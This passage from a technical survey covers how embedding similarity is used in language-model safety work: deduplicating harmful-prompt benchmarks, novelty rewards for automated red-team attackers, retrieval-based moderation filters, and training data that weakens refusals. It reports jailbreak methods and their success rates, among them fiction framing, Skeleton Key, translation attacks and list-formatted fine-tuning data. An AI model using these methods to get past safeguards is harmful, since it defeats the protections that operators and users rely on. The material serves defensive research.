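where m is the size of each group, and a query without copies is a group of one. The ten larger groups have 12, 9, 7, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2 members, and the other 152 queries stand alone. The formula gives 200²/486, or about 82, which would make the intervals too narrow by a factor of 1.56. At the other extreme, if a model's responses to near-copies were no more alike than its responses to unrelated queries, all 200 would count in full. The figure of 162 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 between responses in the same group. Jin and colleagues ran their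 test on 12 models, so they could estimate the real correlation from their own data.

### Greedy deduplication

Embeddings enter when a team wants to remove duplicates that share meaning but not characters. The simplest procedure, greedy deduplication, takes the prompts one at a time:

1. Put the prompts in some order and start an empty list of kept prompts.
2. Compute the embedding of the next prompt.
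3. Find its highest cosine similarity with any prompt already kept.
4. Discard the prompt if that cosine exceeds the threshold. Otherwise add it to the list.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no prompts remain.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes this procedure for exam questions, with a threshold of 0.90. It embeds each question with its correct answer, which should help separate questions that share wording but ask for different things. Harmful prompts usually come without answers, so a red team can compare only the requests.

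The procedure guarantees that no two kept prompts score above the threshold and that every discarded prompt is close to a kept one. The number kept can depend on the order in which prompts are processed. Suppose prompt B has a cosine of 0.92 with both A and C, while A and C have a cosine of 0.85 with each other. With a threshold of 0.90 and the order A, B, C, the procedure keeps A and C. If B comes first, it keeps only B. An alternative rule links every pair above the threshold and treats each chain of links as one group, so it puts all three together in any order. In a large set, such chains can join prompts that have little in common.

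The threshold matters more than the order, and teams set it at very different levels. *SafetyFlow* (2025), a system in which language-model agents assemble a safety benchmark, treats prompts with a cosine similarity above 0.75 as duplicates. It uses the same encoder as Xin's study of mathematics problems, where most of the pairs flagged at 0.80 were false matches. If the same is even roughly true of harmful prompts, SafetyFlow's lower threshold discards many prompts that are not duplicates.

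Some teams cluster prompts instead of setting a similarity threshold. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) used K-means to select a representative subset from more than 22,000 harmful prompts in existing datasets. The user chooses the number of clusters, and K-means assigns each prompt to the cluster whose centre is nearest its embedding. A team then samples from each cluster, which controls how many prompts remain but not how different they are. With too few clusters, different attacks end up in the same cluster, and with too many, versions of one attack end up in several.

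Another option is to sort prompts by harm before comparing them. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test of how models handle dual-use requests, sorts its prompts by harm domain and task type, then drops those that score above 0.7 on Rouge-L, a measure of word overlap that takes word order into account. If prompts are compared only within each group, a weapons request won't be dropped because it shares a sentence with a fraud request. However, two different fraud requests can still be mistaken for duplicates, and the method depends on correct labels.

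After filtering, the same project deliberately adds near-duplicates back. A language model writes four paraphrases of each dual-use prompt so that the testers can see whether a model's behaviour changes with the wording. The paraphrases are useful for this, provided that the testers count each set as one prompt when they calculate error bars.

### Duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is one of the most widely used refusal tests, and other tests have borrowed from it. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured how repetitive AdvBench is. They embedded every prompt with a small Sentence-BERT encoder and compared all pairs at similarity thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99. They called a prompt duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt met the threshold, and unique otherwise.

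Over 45% of AdvBench prompts were duplicated at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique. Golchin and Wetter drew a comparison sample of 520 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and nearly 94% of those were unique at 0.85. The samples had to be the same size because each extra item makes it more likely that the others have a close neighbour.

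HarmBench, a more recent set of harmful requests, is much less repetitive than AdvBench. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, 16% of its 200 standard prompts were duplicated, compared with 3.5% of 200 mathematics problems. For their later experiments, the researchers set the threshold at 0.90 and kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates. That left 207 AdvBench prompts and all 200 HarmBench prompts. Raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 therefore reduced the number of duplicated HarmBench prompts from about 32 to none.

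A team would need to delete fewer prompts than the share of unique prompts suggests. In a set of 100 prompts made up of 50 identical pairs, no prompt is unique, but deleting half of them would remove all the repetition. At a threshold of 0.90, keeping one prompt per group would leave 40% of AdvBench, which is still a large reduction. The repetition also affects the many studies that test only a sample of AdvBench because, as Golchin and Wetter point out, several prompts in the sample may come from the same group.

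#### One harm or one sentence template?

It is less clear what the duplicates have in common. Golchin and Wetter say that prompts with similarity above 0.90 have similar sentence structure and the same malicious intent, so one prompt per group is enough to test a model. They illustrate this with example groups, not a labelled sample. But requests for tutorials on identity theft and on insider trading also share most of their words, and a model might refuse one and answer the other.

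The comparison with mathematics problems doesn't separate the two explanations. AdvBench prompts are short, and the same few opening words often make up much of the prompt. A GSM8K problem usually runs to several sentences with its own characters, objects and numbers. The researchers note that shared openings can raise all the similarity scores in a safety dataset, and say they chose their encoder partly to limit this effect. AdvBench would probably look more repetitive than GSM8K even if every prompt concerned a different crime.

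Researchers could draw pairs of prompts from several ranges of cosine similarity, hide the scores from two reviewers, and ask them whether a full answer to one request would also serve someone who had made the other. The share of "yes" answers in each range would show how many of the 313 prompts removed at 0.90 were really redundant. Xin's study of mathematics problems used much the same design.

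A controlled test could also show whether the encoder's similarity scores depend more on the harm or on the sentence template. Researchers could write 20 harms in each of 20 templates, then compare the cosine similarity of pairs that share a harm with that of pairs that share a template. If the pairs that share a template score higher, a cosine filter will delete prompts about different harms before it deletes rewordings of the same harm.

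Comparing how models respond to the two prompts in a pair is a weak test of whether the prompts ask for the same thing. The ten models that Golchin and Wetter tested complied with fewer than 4% of the original AdvBench prompts on average, so almost any two prompts would get the same response.

### Rewarding an attacker for novelty

Some teams also use similarity scores when generating attacks. In automated red teaming, developers train one language model, the attacker, to write prompts that make another model misbehave. If they reward the attacker only for success, it tends to find one attack that works and repeat it.

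Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a reward for novelty. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, write the embedding part of this reward as the negative of the average cosine between a new attack x and the t attacks before it:

B(x) = −(1/t) Σ cos(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))

where φ(x) is the embedding of x and the xᵢ are the earlier attacks. A separate term rewards new combinations of words.

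Zhao and colleagues show that this reward stagnates as the history grows. Suppose an attack has an average cosine of c with the t attacks before it. If the attacker then repeats it exactly, the history contains one perfect match, and the average rises to (tc + 1)/(t + 1), an increase of only (1 − c)/(t + 1). With c = 0.2, the increase is 0.08 after nine attacks but 0.00008 after 9,999. An attacker that finds one unusual prompt late in training can therefore repeat it and lose almost no reward, and Zhao and colleagues observed this.

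Their remedy is to average over only the k nearest earlier attacks, with k = 16. Once the history contains 16 copies of an attack, all its nearest neighbours are copies, and the reward falls to −1, its lowest value, no matter how long the history is.

They also require responses to reach only a set level of toxicity on average, instead of rewarding the attacker for making them as toxic as possible. Beyond that level, the attacker gains more from varying its attacks. Zhao and colleagues report that their attacks are more varied than those from earlier methods, with similar success rates.

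One of their measures of variety is the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct texts a set effectively contains. It takes the matrix of pairwise similarities, divides it by the number of texts n, and computes

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result. Two identical prompts score 1 and two with a cosine of 0 score 2. Two prompts with a cosine of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05, and score 1.22. This resembles the effective number of queries in FUSE, but it describes only the texts and takes no account of how a model responds to them. The embedding version of the score also uses the same encoder as the novelty reward, so an attacker that learned to exploit that encoder's quirks would score well on both.

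### Removing the goal before comparing styles

An attacker can vary what it asks for, how it asks, or both. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to reward the two kinds of variety separately in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They first had a language model produce thousands of goals, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime. They then trained an attacker to pursue each goal through a series of attempts, rewarding it for differing from its earlier attempts.

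A plain cosine is a poor basis for that reward. The researchers noticed attacks that aimed at different harms but were all requests for satirical opinion pieces, built on the same pattern. To compare only the style, they remove the part of each embedding that represents the goal:

1. Collect the embeddings of all the goals in a training batch. Each goal appears as a short example attack.
2. Use a QR decomposition, a standard method in linear algebra, to find a set of perpendicular directions Q that span the same subspace as those embeddings.
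3. Build the matrix that projects any vector onto that subspace, P = Q(QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀ.
4. Subtract the projection from each attack's embedding, φ_style(p) = φ(p) − φ(p)P, which leaves the part that the goals do not span.
5. Reward the latest attack p_T according to its closest earlier attempt:

R_div = 1 − max over t < T of cos(φ_style(p_t), φ_style(p_T))

Suppose, for example, that embeddings have three numbers and the goals span the first two dimensions. One attack has the embedding (0.8, 0, 0.6) and another has (0, 0.8, 0.6). Their cosine is 0.36, so the attacks look quite different. Subtracting the goal part leaves (0, 0, 0.6) for both, with a cosine of 1. The attacks have different goals but the same style, so the second earns no reward for novelty.

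The separation is only approximate. The example attacks that define the goals have their own style, and the projection removes some of that style too. It also removes more directions when a batch has more goals, until little of the embedding remains to compare.

Beutel and colleagues tested attacker models about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows their results for attempts to obtain unsafe content. The variety scores are based on cosine similarity, and higher scores mean more varied attacks.

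| Attacker | Overall variety | Style variety | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example, no training | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Rewarded for success only | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Rewarded for specific goals | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus overall novelty | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus style novelty instead | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

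The attacker rewarded for style novelty produced the most varied styles of any trained attacker but was somewhat less successful. However, the researchers trained only three versions of each attacker, and the results varied a lot between them. The style score for overall novelty was 0.38 ± 0.14, so its difference from 0.48 is uncertain.

A larger problem, which the variety scores don't measure, is that the attacks rarely achieved their assigned goals. The attackers trained for novelty over several attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, compared with 15% for the attacker rewarded for specific goals alone. The novelty-trained attackers had largely learned to elicit whatever OpenAI's general content filter flagged, and mostly ignored their goals. Beutel and colleagues also found that the curiosity-driven attacks looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their high variety score. An attacker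 could also raise its score by adding arbitrary text, so the researchers had to penalise long attacks.

### Variety of topic and method

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, object to measuring variety with embeddings. They argue that attacks can lie far apart in embedding space without differing in type of harm or style of attack, and that any distance threshold is hard to choose. They instead use a grid of 14 risk categories, such as violent crimes and privacy, by 11 attack styles, such as role play and misspelling. One model assigns each attack a category and another assigns it a style. Coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain at least one attack.

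They compared their method, which trains attackers to fill the grid, with two others. One rewards attackers only for success. The other, based on GFlowNets, samples attacks in proportion to their reward and stores a new attack only if its wording and embedding differ enough from those already stored. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the success-only attacker covered 58% of the grid, the GFlowNets attacker 74% and their method 96%. The order was the same for the other two target models in that comparison.

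These results support a milder objection. The GFlowNets attacker covered 12 to 17 percentage points more of the grid than the success-only attacker, so its variety was not just superficial, although its sampling method may explain part of the gain. The new method had an advantage because it trained on the same grid that the researchers used to score it, but it kept its lead when a different model reassigned the attack styles.

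Counting the covered cells in a grid also has limits. A cell counts as covered even if its only attack fails, and a cell with one attack counts the same as a cell with many different attacks. Requests about nerve gas and anthrax fall into the same category. Embeddings can detect differences within a cell, so the two measures complement each other.

*RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) keeps cosine similarity but changes the encoder. It embeds each prompt together with the target's response, using a safety classifier, a model trained to recognise types of harmful content. Its topic measure is one minus the average cosine similarity to the k nearest neighbours. The idea is that such a classifier represents the harm and ignores most of the wording.

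The tests used attacks that combined various templates with various harms. The table compares an ordinary sentence encoder with the classifier Llama Guard. Scores are multiplied by 100, and the ranges show results across three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Sentence variety | Topic variety |
|---|---|---|
| One template, many harms | 21–27 | 11–15 |
| Many templates, one type of harm | 26–50 | 3–5 |
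| Many templates, many harms | 56 | 16 |

The sentence encoder gave low variety scores to prompts that shared a template but differed in harm, and mostly higher scores to prompts that shared a type of harm. Llama Guard did the reverse. This suggests that some of AdvBench's duplicates describe different harms in the same template. The evidence is indirect because the templates in this test were jailbreaks, which can be much longer than an AdvBench opening, and because two prompts about "economic harm" may still be different requests.

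Using a safety classifier instead doesn't reliably solve the problem. Ding and colleagues tried two others, and neither separated the sets cleanly. One scored the single-template prompts between 11 and 15 and the single-harm prompts between 10 and 17.

Ding and colleagues' topic measure does detect repetition that word-level measures miss. CALM, an earlier attacker, scored nearly as high as their own attacker on variety of wording (20.9 against 21.9) but far lower on variety of topic (1.1 against 13.9). In their examples, CALM wrote repeatedly about assassins in different words.

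### Measuring the loss of variety during training

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (November 2026) tracked how an attacker model's prompts became less varied during training. The study trained the attacker, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and a defender, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, against each other for 12 rounds. The attacker received a reward only when an attack succeeded. In each round, Tava updated the attacker twice, then trained the defender to refuse the attacks that had worked. Tava ran the process three times.

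After every update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 AdvBench requests. For each request b, Tava computed d_b, the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between pairs of attacks. The main measure, Attack Diversity Retention, compares the total after u updates with the total before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before. Before training began, Tava defined a loss of variety as the ADR and its whole 95% confidence interval falling below 0.75 while the attacker kept improving.

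All three runs met the criterion at round 12, with ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. None had met it at round 4 or 8. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the attacker's first attempt beat the original defender rose from 0–4% to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level within the first two updates before declining.

Part of the apparent loss of variety comes from attacks getting longer during training, to about twice their original length in two of the runs. Longer attacks had closer embeddings even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final ADRs were higher, at 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, and all three confidence intervals extended above 0.75 but stayed below 1. The attacks therefore lost some variety, but after accounting for length, there is no longer clear evidence that they lost more than a quarter of it.

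The confidence intervals may also be too narrow. Tava decided to stop after seeing results that already looked like a clear decline, and acknowledges that this makes the intervals optimistic. They were also calculated as if the 26 requests were independent, although AdvBench contains many near-copies. Each run trained its attacker on 96 other AdvBench requests, which may have included near-copies of some of the 26. That would overstate the attacker's success on supposedly new requests.

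The attacker's methods changed as well. The share of successful attacks that framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. The share that asked for the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. Tava labeled each attack with the nearest of seven written descriptions, using the same encoder that measured the spread, so the labels don't provide independent confirmation.

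By the end of training, between 13% and 21% of the attacks were near-duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95, up from less than 5%. Deduplicating at that threshold would have left most of the attacks in place, including any that reused one fictional frame in different words.

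## Retrieving known harmful examples to classify and filter requests

The simplest content filter blocks any request that is similar enough to a stored harmful prompt. Other designs use similarity only to select examples, which a language model reads alongside the request before the system makes a decision.

### Filtering on similarity alone

Alanova and colleagues, whose filter follows the simplest design, wanted to know whether a library of English prompts could catch attacks translated into other languages. They started with 15,237 unsafe prompts from Prompt-Injection-Safety, a public dataset of attempts to make a model ignore its instructions or safety rules. They removed duplicates and malformed entries, then kept only the prompts that at least one of two existing safety classifiers also labeled unsafe, which left a library of 13,811.

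The filter scores a request x by its highest cosine with any embedding c in the library C:

s(x) = max over c in C of cos(f(x), c)

where f(x) is the request's embedding. The researchers set the blocking threshold to catch as many harmful prompts as possible within their 1% limit on false positives.

Under this rule, one close entry is enough to block a request. Wong, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Exploits with Responsible AI Considerations*, instead compare each prompt with the centroid, or mean embedding, of known unsafe prompts, and give the model stricter standing instructions as the similarity rises. This takes only one comparison per prompt, but if the library is varied, a prompt can match an entry exactly and still score low. If a library held 100 prompts with unrelated embeddings, an exact copy of one would have a cosine similarity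 of only 0.1 with the centroid, compared with 1 under the maximum rule. Real embeddings overlap more, so the drop is smaller in practice.

Alanova and colleagues tested their filter on four datasets. One was a separate part of Prompt-Injection-Safety. Safe-Guard contains prompt injections and standard jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. JailbreakBench and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 contain more varied harmful requests, many of which follow no attack template. The table shows the results with the main encoder, BGE-M3. The last two columns give the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

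| Test set | AUROC, English | Caught, English | Caught, translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 0.83 | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| Safe-Guard | 0.993 | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.72 | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.62 | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The researchers attribute the contrast to how repetitive the attacks are. Templated attacks reuse the same patterns, so a new one usually resembles an example in the library. A request from Aegis can concern almost any kind of harm and may have no counterpart there.

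Gaps in the library can't be the whole explanation, though. The Prompt-Injection-Safety test prompts come from the same source as the library, but the filter caught only a quarter of them. A looser threshold caught 98% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 80% of the safe ones, because harmless requests on the same subjects often score highly too. The library contains no safe examples, so the score can't account for a request being closer to a harmless prompt than to a harmful one.

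The figures in the table also depend on setting a suitable threshold for each dataset. Keeping false positives to 1% in English took a threshold of about 0.68 on Safe-Guard and about 0.81 on JailbreakBench and Aegis. An operator has to choose one threshold without knowing which kind of request will arrive. The filter wrongly flagged 22% of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts at 0.71, and would flag at least as many at 0.68. The JailbreakBench results are also less certain than the others because the dataset has only 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

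#### Translations and other encoders

The researchers translated the prompts into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using Google Translate and an open translation model, M2M100. Translation reduced detection by 4 to 13 percentage points on Safe-Guard. On Aegis, detection was slightly higher after translation but remained very low. Detection therefore depended much more on the type of request than on its language.

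The paper gives two sets of AUROCs for the translated Safe-Guard prompts, 0.85 to 0.88 and 0.98 to 0.99. The higher set is more plausible because the filter caught 93.1% of attacks in the M2M100 translations into Russian with a false-positive rate of 4.6%, which implies an AUROC of at least 0.88. The paper also gives two AUROCs for JailbreakBench in English, 0.62 and 0.72, and its other results don't show which is correct.

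All three encoders in the study caught between 92% and 95% of the English Safe-Guard attacks but less than 4% of the English Aegis prompts, so changing the encoder did not solve the main problem. The encoders differed more on translations. On the Prompt-Injection-Safety prompts that M2M100 had translated into Chinese, BGE-M3 caught 21.6% and multilingual E5 caught 4.8%, although the two had performed almost equally in English. Their AUROCs on the Chinese prompts were much closer, at 0.78 and 0.73.

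#### Larger libraries

Adding an entry to the library can raise a request's highest cosine similarity to any entry, but never lower it. At a fixed threshold, adding entries therefore catches at least as many harmful requests and wrongly flags at least as many harmless ones. Alanova and colleagues measured both effects by using only part of their library. These are their results for English prompts.

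| Test set | Caught, quarter of library | Caught, full library | Wrongly flagged, quarter | Wrongly flagged, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 94.8% | 98.1% | 63.2% | 80.1% |
| Safe-Guard | 82.4% | 94.0% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 62.0% | 80.0% | 28.0% | 55.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 16.9% | 28.8% | 5.5% | 11.8% |

Expanding the library is clearly worthwhile for Safe-Guard. For JailbreakBench, the full library catches 18 more harmful prompts in every 100 but also flags 27 more harmless ones. An operator could raise the threshold to flag fewer harmless prompts, but the filter would then miss some of the additional harmful ones.

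#### How many attacks the filter stops

The researchers also sent the harmful prompts to three language models, with and without the filter, and counted the successful attacks. On average, the filter reduced successful attacks by 96% on Prompt-Injection-Safety, 50% on Safe-Guard, 44% on JailbreakBench and 19% on Aegis.

The 96% figure can't be for a filter with a 1% false-positive rate. One test used 500 harmful prompts that M2M100 had translated into Russian. Five attacks succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, and these were 62.5% of the prompts that got past the filter, so only eight got past. At a 1% false-positive rate, the filter catches 22% of these prompts and would have let through about 390. The test must have used a much lower threshold, which would also have blocked many safe prompts.

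The Safe-Guard results have the opposite problem, because the filter protects less than its detection rate suggests. In the same language and with the same target model, it let through about 28% of the harmful prompts but 47% of the successful attacks. The prompts least similar to the library were also more likely to succeed as attacks.

### False alarms among a million requests

Harmful requests are much rarer in ordinary use than in a test set, so most of the requests a filter flags can be false alarms even when its false-positive rate is low. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter with a 1% false-positive rate wrongly flags 9,990 of the other 999,000.

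If the harmful requests are like the Safe-Guard attacks, the filter catches 919 of them, and about one flagged request in 12 is harmful. If they are like the English Aegis prompts, it catches 33, and only about one flagged request in 304 is harmful. In general, the filter's precision is

precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of all requests that are harmful, t is the true-positive rate and f is the false-positive rate. About 30% of the prompts in Safe-Guard are harmful, and there the same filter had a precision of 97.6%. With one harmful request in a thousand, its precision is 8.4%. To make even half of its flags correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no loss of detection.

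If the service refuses every flagged request, it turns away 9,990 legitimate ones. If it sends flagged requests to a human reviewer or a slower model instead, the reviewer checks about 11,000 requests rather than a million, which is useful when most attacks follow templates. With requests like those in Aegis, however, the reviewer would never see 967 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.62 would catch half of them, but it would also flag about 292,000 harmless requests.

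Alanova and colleagues therefore recommend their filter only as a first layer. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that runs further checks after the library lookup. These checks can stop some attacks that were paraphrased to fall below the retrieval threshold.

### Class-RAG: retrieved examples as evidence

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means finding relevant texts and giving them to a language model before it answers. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Class-RAG*, used it to moderate prompts for generative AI products at Meta. They wanted to be able to respond to a new kind of harm within hours by editing a library, because retraining a classifier usually takes days or weeks. Their system works as follows:

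1. The developers build a library with a safe half and an unsafe half. They started from CoPro, a dataset in which unsafe prompts come with safe rewrites, grouped by concept. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters and kept the most central prompt from each, then did the same for the unsafe prompts. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples.
2. A large language model writes a short explanation of each example's label.
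3. When a new prompt arrives, an encoder computes its embedding, and the system retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones.
4. A smaller language model, Llama-3-8B, reads the prompt with the four examples, their labels and their explanations. The developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further) to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and they use its probability of answering "unsafe" as the score.

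Retrieval doesn't need a similarity threshold here because the classifier always receives both harmful and harmless examples from the library. It can then compare a request about poison with precedents of both kinds. During training, the classifier also had to cite the examples that supported its answer and give a reason. In use, it stops after the answer to save time, so an operator can see which examples the system retrieved but not which ones influenced the answer.

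The system depends heavily on the quality of the library's labels. One training example in *Class-RAG* is a sentence about a surgeon guiding a scalpel through tissue, which the dataset labels "unsafe". The nearest safe and unsafe examples are both almost identical to it, and the unsafe one is labelled that way because it might encourage self-harm. A classifier that learns from such examples can score well on the dataset and still block a harmless description of surgery.

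#### Results and updates to the library

Chen and colleagues measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all true-positive rates. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing scores about the share of harmful prompts in the test. On unaltered CoPro prompts, Class-RAG and the same language model fine-tuned without retrieval both scored 1.000, so retrieving examples could not improve the score.

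The differences appeared when the researchers altered the prompts with typing errors, inserted spaces, lookalike characters and similar changes. Class-RAG's average score across the original prompts and eight kinds of alteration was 0.938 on one CoPro test set, compared with 0.908 for the model without retrieval. On a second test set, the averages were 0.920 and 0.915. With a different encoder, Class-RAG scored 0.901 on the second set, lower than the model without retrieval.

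Such changes can also cause the system to retrieve unrelated examples. In one case, the prompt described a clock tower but had stray spaces inside its words. The system retrieved two unsafe examples about old men and two safe ones about a festival-goer and a laughing child. The classifier then has to recognise that the examples are irrelevant.

Updating the library produced the strongest result. The original Class-RAG scored only 0.229 on I2P++, a dataset unlike the one it had trained on. Adding 1,691 examples from other parts of I2P++ and from a third dataset, Unsafe Diffusion, raised the I2P++ score to 0.791 without retraining. The score on Unsafe Diffusion rose from 0.917 to 0.985. Adding just 212 examples raised the average I2P++ score across original and altered prompts from 0.235 to 0.501, about 60% of the gain from adding all 1,691.

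Part of the I2P++ improvement may come from new examples that help the classifier recognize image captions rather than harm. The researchers built that dataset by combining unsafe prompts from one source with ordinary image captions from another, and counted all the captions as safe. A fairer test would use safe and unsafe prompts written in the same style.

Irrelevant examples can also make classification worse. The same classifier scored 0.377 on the unaltered I2P++ prompts with no retrieved examples, but 0.229 with four examples from the original library. If a team deploys such a system on unfamiliar requests, retrieval could reduce its accuracy until the team adds suitable examples.

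To test whether the classifier follows its examples, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier's answer changed from "safe" to "unsafe" for 99.5% of the safe prompts, but from "unsafe" to "safe" for only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. They attribute the difference to the language model's own safety training. Operators can therefore make the system stricter by editing the library, but making it more permissive is much harder. This is a sensible default for obvious harms, but it is less helpful when the system refuses legitimate questions from toxicologists.

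### When the rules change

In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of changing a platform's moderation policy. They collected 50,000 posts from the social network Xiaohongshu and had moderators grade them for hostility between men and women, from safe to high risk. They then applied a revised policy with new exemptions, which changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

Their system labels a post by a vote among retrieved examples, with no classifier to read them. A trained model called NoteCap first reduces each post to its riskiest phrases, main claim, topic and type of expression, and an encoder embeds this summary. The system then finds the 16 nearest cases in a library of 40,000. Each case votes for its own label, but only if its cosine similarity with the new post reaches a threshold set for that case. Cases in which the risk is only implicit have higher thresholds, because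 many harmless posts would otherwise match them. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human if no case is close enough to vote.

Lu and colleagues compared this method with Class-RAG. Averaged over the four risk levels, this method's precision was 84.6% under the original policy and 82.9% under the revised one, while Class-RAG's fell from 79.5% to 66.0%. The true-positive rates followed the same pattern. Class-RAG's fall fits Chen and colleagues' experiment with reversed labels, in which the classifier still gave many of its earlier judgements. A voting rule doesn't retain earlier judgements, since changing a case's label changes its vote immediately.

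The size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain. Lu and colleagues also tested both systems on CoPro, where their version of Class-RAG had a precision of 83.0% on safe prompts. The original Class-RAG separated safe and unsafe CoPro prompts almost perfectly. The task was different, with five categories instead of two, but the reconstruction may still have been weaker than Meta's system. The updates also required expert work. If the 10,000 changed labels were spread evenly, experts had to supply about 8,000 of them for the library.

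#### Changing the text before embedding it

*CaseLaw* also tests how the text given to the encoder affects classification, using the same encoder throughout on 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe posts. When the researchers embedded the original text, the system correctly identified 64.6% of the unsafe posts and 68.8% of the safe ones. These figures rose to 72.5% and 74.5% with an ordinary summary from a language model, and to 85.2% and 88.0% with NoteCap's structured version. Guessing would score 50%, so embedding the original text helped fairly little.

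Only part of the gain should be credited to embeddings, because Lu and colleagues trained NoteCap on 100,000 annotated posts to find phrases that might break a rule. NoteCap therefore handled much of the moderation before the system computed cosine similarity. Still, the result suggests that the encoder retains some information about risk, and that irrelevant text can obscure it.

Lu and colleagues also advise against storing many nearly identical cases, because a cluster of them can outnumber the other retrieved cases and repeat the same labelling error. But a deduplication filter that removes similar cases with different labels may delete the distinction moderators most need.

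### Showing the model examples of refusals

Retrieved examples can also go directly to the model that answers the user. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) built a library of 50,000 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. For every new request, their system retrieves the most similar examples, usually four, and places them before the request with an instruction to answer safely.

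The researchers tested three attacks that the original library did not cover. For each, they added 100 examples to the library and tested on another 100 prompts. ReNeLLM hides a harmful request inside another task, and its average success rate across three models fell from 58.3% to 9.7% after the update. The rate for Skeleton Key, an attempt to persuade a model to loosen its own rules, fell from 53.4% to 20.4%. Translating requests into Marathi worked 13.3% of the time before the update and never worked after it.

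With only 8 to 16 examples of ReNeLLM or Skeleton Key in the library, nearly all the examples the system retrieved for those attacks were of the right type, even from a library of 50,000. The encoder easily picks up the attacks' distinctive templates, so its sensitivity to format, a drawback when removing duplicates, is useful here. Finding the right examples did not always stop the attack, though. Skeleton Key still succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model 32.6% of the time, down from 42.9%.

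The models' ordinary performance hardly changed: their average score on MMLU stayed at 63.3%, and their score on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell by about one point. But few school mathematics problems resemble harmful requests. The library contains only refusals, so a harmless question about explosives would retrieve four examples of a model refusing to discuss something similar. Tests with such questions would better measure how many legitimate requests the method blocks.

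*LiSA* (2026) tries to turn occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a fixed safety filter, because reports of failures in deployment are usually sparse and frequent retraining is often impractical.

### Matching training data against harmful examples

Developers can search training data the same way they search incoming requests. Fine-tuning a model on harmless text can weaken its refusals, and developers want to know in advance which texts will have this effect. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) tested whether similarity to harmful examples could identify those texts.

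They used ten harmful instructions, each paired with an answer that complied, as reference examples, or "anchors". They then searched Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, after removing openly harmful content from it. They represented each example by the internal state of the language model Llama-2-7B-Chat at the end of the answer, rather than by an encoder's embedding, and selected the 100 Alpaca examples with the highest cosines to the anchors. After fine-tuning on these, the model gave harmful answers to 71.0% of AdvBench requests, compared with 13.0% after fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples and 65.8% after fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples.

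The selected examples had little to do with crime. The top matches were all lists or bullet points answering requests such as one for three tips on staying healthy. Their most obvious similarity to instructions for a crime was the format, a series of numbered steps. In a search for harmful content, they would all be false matches.

He and colleagues confirmed that the list format itself caused much of the harmful behavior. They took 100 random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, in some cases by little more than adding "1." at the start. This raised the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning from 13.0% to 55.5%. They tentatively suggest that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, so a model that has learned to begin with "1." is less likely to begin with an apology.

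Similarity to harmful examples is still an unreliable guide to risk. On GSM8K, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the 100 problems most similar to the anchors and another on the 100 least similar. The first model gave harmful answers 18.3% of the time and the second 47.3%, the opposite of what the method predicts.

#### Comparing against refusals as well

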